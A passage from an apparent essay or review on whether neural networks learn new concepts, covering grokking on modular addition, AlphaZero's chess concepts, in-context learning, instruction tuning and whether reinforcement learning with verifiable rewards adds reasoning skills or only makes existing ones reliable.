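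*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) examines how features change during pretraining. It compares versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, trained on between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Early features often responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole grammatical categories, such as nouns made from verbs. Some of these later features kept becoming more abstract after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. The model was trained only to predict text, and nobody had labelled these categories for it.

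### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a network's new features solve a task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement known as grokking.

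The network had found a method based on trigonometry:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It adds the two angles by combining these values, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is exactly 1 when c is correct.
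4. It adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14, but −0.990 with k = 35. If all five values count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, while the correct answer scores 5.

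Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance without the five key frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also found that the method had developed gradually before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the answers that the network had memorised. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) describes another interpretation of grokking, in which a network begins with lazy training and later starts to learn features.

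*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings had led to different circuits, and proposes a single abstract algorithm behind them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in an image generator that does the sums with pictures. No one built sines and cosines into these networks; they developed during training, apparently because the task favours them.

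### Chess ideas that were new to grandmasters

The method for modular addition was new to the network but used mathematics that people already knew. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, may have gone further. It learned chess by reinforcement learning, playing against itself without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from the activity of its neurons.

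Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same network for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge that corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, or a weighted combination of its neurons. In each position, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions along which the continuation it preferred scored consistently higher, or consistently lower, than those it rejected.

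They then applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves improved after training on examples of the concept. Second, the concept had to fit the network's activity in AlphaZero's games better than its activity in human games. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both.

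In one of the resulting positions, AlphaZero moves its queen back to begin slowly regrouping on the other side of the board. Most players would instead use a rook to keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero's plan reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to find the best moves in positions like this one. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in examples of the same concepts. When tested again, all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Four players are too few to show how well such teaching works in general, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that the directions correspond to something a person can learn and use.

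It is less clear how new the concepts are. The second filter compares games, so it may pass ideas that grandmasters know but rarely play. Schut and colleagues also say that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against usual human principles. The concepts are therefore better evidence for new compositions than for new primitives.

### Are learned features new primitives?

Training does not increase a network's expressive power. Every feature described here combines additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations that the designers built in. The weights that produce the trigonometric method were among the possible settings before training began.

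But Fodor's argument requires a learner to state each hypothesis using concepts it already has, not just to have a fixed set of possible settings. The parity network does not do this, because it has no representation of the right triple until training builds one. The possible settings are states the network could be in, not thoughts it can already have. If being able to acquire a feature were enough to possess it, an untrained network would possess nearly every feature, just as babies would possess QUARK in Rey's sense.

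Whether a feature is primitive depends on what we count as its parts. In the modular addition network, cos(wa) comes directly from a table of weights. Weights are not features, so cos(wa) is a new primitive at the level of features, even though it has parts of another kind, as Rule and Piantadosi suggest human concepts do. The network builds cos(w(a + b)) from the sines and cosines of a and b, so that feature is a composition.

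Fodor could reply that adjusting weights is a brute physical process, like locking, and so does not count as learning. But each adjustment depends on how the network's answers compare with the correct ones. A parity network ends up relying on the 4th, 17th and 31st inputs because those inputs determine the answer in its training examples.

A better reply is that these features are not concepts. A concept can be part of many different thoughts, but the network uses cos(wa) only for the one task it performs. Features for grammatical categories are closer to concepts because a language model can use them in any sentence, but this doesn't show that the model can combine them as freely as people combine DOG and NOT.

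Training can therefore give a network new primitive features, though it's less certain that any of them are concepts. The features a network has before training are a poor guide to what it will be able to do afterward. The parity network, for example, has no feature for the right triple until training builds one, and the data determine which triple that is.

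## Whether prompts and instructions teach or only select

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't build new features as training does. But it can still lead a model to do something unusual. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) gave the base model Llama 3 the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it continued with 12. Each answer is one more than the true sum, a rule the model apparently inferred from the two examples.

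When a model performs a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the prompt may have taught it the task or only selected a task it had already learned. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes in-context learning in the first way, as generalising from a few examples to tasks and concepts that nobody has directly trained the model on. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) mentions theories of the second kind, including one in which the model does something like Bayesian inference.

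The calculation would resemble the one for the trick coin. Suppose the model starts out treating ordinary addition as a million times more likely than addition plus one, and that in text about ordinary addition, one sum in 10,000 has an answer that is one too high. Each example then multiplies the odds of addition plus one by 10,000, so after two examples it is 100 times as likely as ordinary addition. The model switches quickly, but only because addition plus one was already on its list of possible tasks.

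Composition is a possibility between these two. The model may know how to add and how to go up by one, and the examples may lead it to combine these skills for the first time. Researchers can look for signs of this inside the network.

### How a model adds one too many

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models example sums whose answers were all one too high. The correct answer to the test question never appeared among the examples, so the models could not copy it. All six did better with more examples, and two, Llama-3 and Phi-4, were nearly perfect after eight.

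The researchers then traced the computation in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They concentrated on its attention heads, the units that carry information from one part of a text to another. Their explanation goes like this:

1. After "1 + 1 =", the early layers compute the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The prompt then gives 3, and one group of heads records the discrepancy.
3. After "3 + 3 =", a second group of heads retrieves this record and changes the answer from 6 to 7.

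To test the explanation, they took six heads from the second group and replaced their output with what the same heads produce when the examples show ordinary addition. Accuracy on the modified task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

The heads add one only in combination. For an answer x, one head makes x + 1 more likely, another makes x − 1 less likely, and a third favours all digits above x. The same heads also help when the answers are two too high, when the correct letter in a multiple-choice test moves along by one, and when a cipher replaces each letter with a later one. Their contribution changes with the size of the shift. The model therefore seems to compute the usual sum and apply a change that it infers from the prompt, which is composition, rather than use a complete stored task of "addition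 plus one". Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the parts they identified do not fully account for the behaviour.

They also found that Gemma-2 could learn from a prompt to add 2 to every sum, but mostly failed to learn when to add 2. They tested this with addition in base 8, where the only digits are 0 to 7, so 13 + 35 is 50. For the two-digit sums in their test, a model can get the right answer by adding in base 10 and then adding 2 if the last digits sum to 8 or more. With 32 examples each time, Gemma-2 was right in 93 of 100 cases where the last digits summed to less than 8 and no change was needed. It was right in only 16 of 100 where they summed to 8 or 9, and 14 of 100 where they summed to 10 or more.

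### Examples that contradict earlier learning

Suppose the examples in a prompt label friendly film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive". A model that only uses the examples to recognize that its task is to classify reviews will still use the labels in the usual way, while one that learns the new rule from them will swap the labels as the prompt does.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models followed flipped labels in a prompt's examples, while small models kept to the usual ones. GPT-3 models fell between the two and did no better or worse than guessing. The small models also lost more accuracy when the labels had nothing to do with the task. But a model may not need to be large to do this. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models in its experiments, including some with only 1.2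 to 1.4 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a passage.

Instruction tuning can weaken a model's ability to follow flipped labels in a prompt. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a remedy in which models are trained on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. These models followed flipped labels much better than ordinary instruction-tuned ones, although their training included no flipped labels. Their average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing.

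These results count against the simplest version of selection, in which the prompt only selects a task the model has already learned. A model that had only learned to classify reviews in the usual way would give the wrong answers. But a model can give the right answers by classifying each review as usual and then swapping the label, so the results don't show that it has gained a new primitive.

A prompt can also introduce new vocabulary. Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Dancing with Deer*, invented ten phrases, including "to wink at Pringles", which means to indulge briefly in something fun or frivolous. They gave the model GPT-4o a definition and one example of each, then asked about a new sentence, such as "I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." GPT-4o interpreted all ten correctly. The phrases could not have been in its training data, so it must have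 got their meanings from the prompt.

This is like the student who acquires the concept VALID ARGUMENT from a teacher's definition. The model already had the concepts "indulge" and "frivolous", and the prompt gave it a temporary name for a combination of such concepts. The name is useful, but it doesn't let the model express anything it couldn't already express in a longer sentence.

The models did worse on ten questions that each combined more than one invented phrase. GPT-4o got seven right and o1, a model that reasons before answering, got six. The researchers conclude that people can reason about such combinations more consistently than the models can. The evidence is weak because there were only ten questions and three people, two of whom had co-written the paper. Two of the three people had trouble with a question about whether speakers were "dancing with different species of deer"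 if "the cables were dry". The researchers judged answers by whether the explanation was reasonable, and on this question they accepted two different answers from the people. On average, people matched the majority answer 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 58%, but the people's own votes had helped decide the majority.

### Why familiar material is easier

If a model learned a general rule from a prompt, we might expect it to apply the rule equally well to any input. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking Pythia models to complete patterns of random tokens. After seeing "Category 40 ids node", some unrelated tokens and then "Category 40 ids", a model should continue with "node". The models could do this even though they are very unlikely to have seen the same sequences in training, but they did worse when the tokens were rare or when the researchers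 obscured the pattern. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a symbolic algorithm that works the same way on every input.

The effect of rare tokens could arise even if the model has a general rule. A network must represent a token before it can copy it, and it has had little practice with rare ones, so it may be applying the rule to poor representations.

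*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on 11 kinds of task, changing one assumption in each. For example, the models had to add in base 9, run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. The study also included simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check whether a model had understood the change.

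Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. That seems right, but the prompt may still have taught them something. A person who adds fluently in base 10 would probably also make more mistakes in base 9. A skill is reliable success under stated conditions, so a model can have the skill of adding in base 10 and only part of the skill of adding in base 9.

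The problem persists in more recent models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on questions whose premises contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The models often recited known facts instead of reasoning from the premise they were given.

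Writing out the steps can help. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces several answers to the sum 66 + 50 in base 7. One gives 116, which is the ordinary sum with "base 7" written after it. Another converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts this back to 146, which is correct. The second answer shows how a model can avoid the habitual answer and reach an unfamiliar one using only familiar operations, though a few samples can't show how reliably models do this.

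### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning does change a model's weights, so it could in principle add abilities that no prompt would bring out. Bigoulaeva and colleagues investigated this by instruction-tuning 90 models in various ways, starting from two sizes of Llama-2 and one of Mistral. For their main models, they used 20,000 training examples from 37 tasks. They compared five settings:

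- the base model with no examples in the prompt;
- the base model with correct examples of the task;
- an instruction-tuned model with no examples;
- a second instruction-tuned model, which they had trained to write its own examples before answering;
- the base model with the examples that the second tuned model had written.

The last setting separates identifying a task from being able to do it. If the tuned model has identified the task, its examples should help the base model.

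The researchers report a statistically significant correlation between the scores of the base and instruction-tuned models. For the larger Llama-2, which has 13 billion parameters, their published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.68 across 21 tasks between the base model with correct examples and the ordinary tuned model. (A value of 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both models.) Mixing different kinds of score might account for part of this, but the correlation is still about 0.70 if we keep only the 14 multiple-choice tasks and subtract the score expected from guessing.

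Some of the individual scores for this model, in per cent, are more informative:

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Strange stories | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Tracking seven objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Causal judgement | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
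| School mathematics | – | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

The first six tasks were unlike any in the instruction tuning, and on all six the base model with examples did slightly better than the tuned model. In school mathematics, examples written by the second tuned model raised the base model's score from 0.7% to 52.0%. A few examples could hardly teach a model arithmetic from nothing, so the base model must already have had most of this ability. The examples may mainly have shown it how to set out an answer. For tasks like this, it is more accurate to say that prompts and instruction tuning both select existing abilities than that they teach new ones.

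### Does the correlation show a ceiling?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and conclude that pretraining data limits what instruction-tuned models can do, with some added influence from the tuning data. The correlation cannot establish this, because it would be perfect even if tuning added 40 points to every score and made the model far better at everything. On SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the base model with examples was barely better than guessing. The tuned model, whose training included this task, was right four times out of five.

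The other six tasks are better evidence for a ceiling, because the tuned model never did better than the base model given examples. But on three of them neither model was much better than guessing, so there was little skill to compare.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The researchers tuned Llama-2 on every group of tasks except inference between sentences, then tested it on MNLI, a task from the excluded group. The tuned models averaged 51.2%, compared with 41.5% for the base model with examples of MNLI itself, and they did better in all three training runs. Tuning on other tasks had improved performance on a kind of task that the tuning left out. The base model may already have had the ability and needed better examples to show it, but in that case its score with the examples it got was not the limit of what it could do.

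How far these results apply to current models is also doubtful. Llama-2 and the first Mistral model date from 2023, and the versions in this study had at most 13 billion parameters. Their instruction tuning was a single pass through 20,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Developers now train much larger models on the models' own attempts at difficult problems, which can reward a sequence of steps that no person has demonstrated. The study shows that light instruction tuning of small models mostly brings out what examples in a prompt could also bring out, but it didn't test whether heavier training does more.

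### Context-directed extrapolation

In the paper with the "1 + 3 = 5" example, Bonial and colleagues offer a general explanation of such results, which they call context-directed extrapolation. They argue that language models extrapolate from patterns in their training, called priors, and that the prompt directs them to the relevant ones. In their view, this is more than repeating likely text, but it is not reasoning as people do it. Base models need examples to direct them to the right priors, while instruction-tuned models can manage with an instruction.

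The researchers use a scale from educational theory to describe what language models can't do. On this scale, a student who can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar verbs *understands* the concept, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language *applies* it. They think language models understand concepts but do not apply them. Someone who writes a prompt with worked examples has already found the relevant pattern, so the model does not have to.

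Much of their evidence comes from older models. In a 2023 study they cite, the best models scored 0.40 on a test of recognising social blunders, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. They also rely on Wu and colleagues' altered tasks and Niu and colleagues' rare tokens.

They predict first that changes to a prompt that preserve the task's meaning should affect results more than changes that preserve its surface form but disrupt the cue that selects the prior. This is puzzling, because if a model depends on the cue, disrupting it should affect results most. They may have in mind rewordings that keep the meaning but lose the cue. They also predict that when the relevant priors are weak or ambiguous, a model's results on tests of application should vary a lot, even if it remains good at remembering and understanding. That is plausible, but almost any theory of learning predicts less reliable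 results on unfamiliar tasks.

They also write that their account would be "incomplete" if a model could still apply its knowledge under "adversarial context perturbations that explicitly rule out training priors".

The account covers only language models that work with text alone. It excludes agents, models that use tools, and systems that combine a language model with other kinds of program, because feedback and explicit computation can change a system's abilities. The restriction is reasonable, but it leaves out many of the systems people now use. It may also exclude some of the most striking recent evidence, such as AI proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures, where the system could run code or use a proof checker.

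### Has anything met the falsifier?

Addition plus one does not meet the falsifier, even though its examples contradict ordinary addition, surely one of the strongest priors a model has, and Llama-3 and Phi-4 still got nearly every answer right. Bonial and colleagues use the same task to illustrate their own account, and they could reply that the examples display the pattern, so the model only has to understand it, and that going up by one is itself a prior. Flipped labels and "winking at Pringles" fail to meet the falsifier for the same reason.

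Base-8 addition is a stricter test, because the model's usual answer is wrong only in some cases, and the model has to identify them. Gemma-2 mostly failed it, as the account predicts. The two models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* also did much worse when the premises contradicted facts they had learned. These results support the account for models with up to 9 billion parameters but are poor evidence about the largest models of 2026. The correct base-7 answer suggests how a reasoning model might pass such a test, though Bonial and colleagues could again reply that converting between bases is familiar from training.

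One can always attribute a model's success to priors, because any task it can do must draw on something it learned. The researchers also count the effects of post-training as priors, so a skill gained from reinforcement learning would become a prior as soon as the model had it. If every part of a successful answer can count as a prior, no test can rule out all of them. Rey's claim that children possess number concepts before they can use them has the same weakness.

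The falsifier would be more useful if researchers had to say in advance which priors a test excludes. They could first use Qu's two measures to check how reliably a model does each step of a task and how often it already completes the whole task. If it could do the steps but almost never the whole task, and an instruction that did not reveal the order of the steps made it reliable, the model would have found the combination itself. It would still be combining old parts, but it would be hard to describe this as selecting a task the model had already learned.

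## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or makes old ones reliable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might add more to a model than light instruction tuning does, because it can reward solutions that nobody has demonstrated. Developers rely on it for much of their models' progress in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it adds skills or only makes old ones more reliable.

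### One round of training

A common version of this training, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
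4. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Every word of an attempt gets the same number, so when a successful attempt contains a mistake, training makes the mistake more likely too.

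If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the differences are zero and the weights do not change. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in only 0.8% of groups of eight, so it will usually learn nothing from that problem, though practice on other problems may help.

### How a base model can overtake a trained one

Researchers usually look for new skills by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after training. For a problem with success rate p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because p differs between problems, researchers calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results.

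Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test with probability 0.001. After training, it solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 60% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 60% |
| 4,096 | 98.3% | 60% |

The trained model solves more problems than the original when each gets fewer than 916 attempts per problem, and the original solves more beyond that point. Training makes the model far more useful, but leaves it unable to solve 40% of the problems that it previously had some chance of solving, however many attempts it gets.

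If skill means reliable success, the base model in this example has none. With a large k, pass@k measures something closer to support. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of problems that a model has any chance of solving. Even UNIFORM, the program that answers at random, would eventually score 100%. The paper proposes counting the problems that a model solves with at least a chosen reliability. At a threshold of 50%, the base model in the table scores 0% and the trained model scores 60%.

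### Yue and colleagues' experiments

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossings in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six sets of test problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with pictures, most of which had gone through instruction tuning first.

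The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On a set of problems called Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Even trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. When the researchers ran the training themselves, the share of training problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Trying six versions of the algorithm made little difference. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

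Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model's reasoning comes from its base model and cannot go beyond it. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions fairly high probabilities, similar to those of its own more typical solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

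*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small mathematical model. After training, the model solved 29 arithmetic problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 random attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt, so training amplified an ability it already had.

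By contrast, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which supplied many of the trained models for Yue and colleagues' tests, reports that training raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points and interprets this as strong evidence that training does more than rerank old answers. Both sets of results can be right, because the pass@k curves of the base and trained models may be far apart at ten attempts and still cross at several hundred.

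Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate complete solutions written by a stronger teacher. A version of Qwen2.5-Math that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. A teacher can supply a correct solution that the student would never have written, while GRPO can reward only what the student writes. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, and the comparison doesn't show how it acquired what the student gained from it.

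### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A program that only guessed would have the same curve as the base model in the table, with a pass@1024 of 64%. Real base models may therefore catch up by guessing.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On the school arithmetic test, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. With enough attempts, the base model also overtook the trained model in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore can't fully explain the base model's success, although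 the AIME check covered very few problems.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva and differed little from the base model on two easier tests, where the base model soon found correct solutions too.

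The judge may have accepted some bad reasoning, which probably helped the base model more than the trained one, because more of the base model's correct answers came from bad reasoning. But Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge may also have rejected sound solutions that skipped steps, which may have exaggerated the trained model's lead. They checked some of its verdicts by hand and had it judge each solution several times, which reduces these risks but does not remove them.

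They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If good reasoning leads to correct answers more often than bad reasoning does, attempts with good reasoning will score above the group's average more often. GRPO will then make such reasoning more likely, even though the program checks only the answer. But the training can go wrong, because it also rewards bad reasoning that usually leads to the correct answer.

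### Why training can lose solutions

Training can make a model worse at some problems because the model has to divide its attempts among different methods. Suppose one method solves 70% of problems and another solves only the remaining 30%. A base model that uses each method half the time will succeed on 50% of first attempts and solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts. Training rewards the more widely useful method more often. If the model ends up using that method 99% of the time, its first-attempt success rate rises to 69.6%, but the share of problems it solves within 64 attempts (pass@64) falls to about 84%.

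In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves a general version of this. If each method solves some problems that no other method can, any shift between methods that raises average first-attempt success must make at least one problem harder to solve. If the hardest problems can also be solved only by methods with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one at some number of attempts, k. Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier".

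Much of that conclusion follows from how Liu sets up the problem. Liu assumes that the methods and their success rates are fixed, and that training can change only how often the model uses each one. Fodor's learner likewise cannot add to its list of hypotheses. Real training changes the weights, which may improve a method or produce a new one. Liu's theorem explains why curves cross when training only redistributes attempts, but it does not establish whether training ever does more than that.

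The losses may also be partly avoidable. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that they were concentrated on problems the base model solved too rarely for correct attempts to appear reliably in training groups. When Zhou trained the model to stay close to its base version on these problems, it had higher first-attempt accuracy and solved more problems with many attempts than a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

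### Does longer training help?

Some researchers think the early experiments stopped too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a long run might first narrow a model's abilities and then widen them. It shows that the expected push on each possible next word is proportional to the word's current probability. Suppose one opening step has a probability of 30% and leads to a correct answer half the time, while another has a probability of 0.1% and almost always leads to one. At first, training mostly reinforces the common step, because the model takes it 300 times as often. Once the common step is close to its maximum probability, it has little left to gain. If the model then happens to take the rare step, that step scores above average and begins to replace the common one. Longer training could help in this way, but only if the model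 sometimes takes the rare step.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that training a model for 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The best-known attempt at long training is ProRL, a method from Nvidia researchers that uses several measures to keep a model trying varied solutions. Its developers reported that a small model trained this way could solve kinds of puzzle that it could not solve before the training.

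A team that included four of ProRL's developers later tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*). They compared the second version with its starting model on 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 at least once, and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. Some of these differences must be luck, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and miss it in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

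The results varied a lot between tasks:

- On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%. Both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.
- On a puzzle about counting legs, it raised first-attempt success from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%.
- On three other puzzles, including another version of graph colouring, the trained model stayed ahead even with the largest number of attempts.

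Although long training therefore let the model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Raising the success rate from 12% to 96% still counts as a new skill in the sense of reliable success, but the pass@k test shows that the model could already produce the solutions before training.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating worked solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the reinforcement learning model scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but the imitation model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

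A model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes stays ahead of its earlier version even when both get many attempts at each problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write precise, checkable specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems after reinforcement learning and 85.7% before it. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never solved, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. The earlier version had already been fine-tuned on this task, so the comparison doesn't show what the original base model could do. The gap also narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the earlier version still solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the final version did with eight.

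### Two opening words and a few decisions

If training mostly makes old skills reliable, much of the benefit should be available without it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, achieved this by choosing the start of a base model's answer. They started Olmo-3-7B's answer with two tokens (a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay") and let the model continue on its own. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%.

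The word "Okay" gives no hint about how to solve a problem, but Wang and colleagues found that it begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late part of Olmo's pretraining data. Starting an answer with "Okay" therefore leads the model to continue as those examples do. To test this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a sample of the data and trained the model on it. When an answer began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data got 2.4% of the problems right, and the one trained on the edited data got 37.2%. Reinforcement learning made the useful openings much more common, which accounts for much of its benefit in these models.

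The effect is smaller on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin its responses with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

The researchers then let the base model write its answers, but compared its preferred next token with the trained model's at every step and used the trained model's choice where the two differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and these substitutions raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Using the base model's own first choice at those positions, after the same opening, gave an accuracy of only 14.7%.

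One problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Factorising the expression gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the correct total is 117. In the researchers' example, the base model misses this overlap, while the trained model stops to check for one. But when the researchers forced the base model to pause by writing "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its accuracy on the 120 problems fell to 4.5%.

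A change at 4% of positions could still amount to a new skill. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made roughly 250 choices in each, and knowing what to write at those points could be most of what it takes to solve a hard problem. However, with 256 attempts, the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, so the base model could sometimes make enough good choices by itself. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that training created reasoning the base model could not produce.

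### When no attempt succeeds

In all these experiments, the starting model could already solve many of the problems some of the time. If a model never succeeds, a reward for correct answers gives it nothing to learn from.

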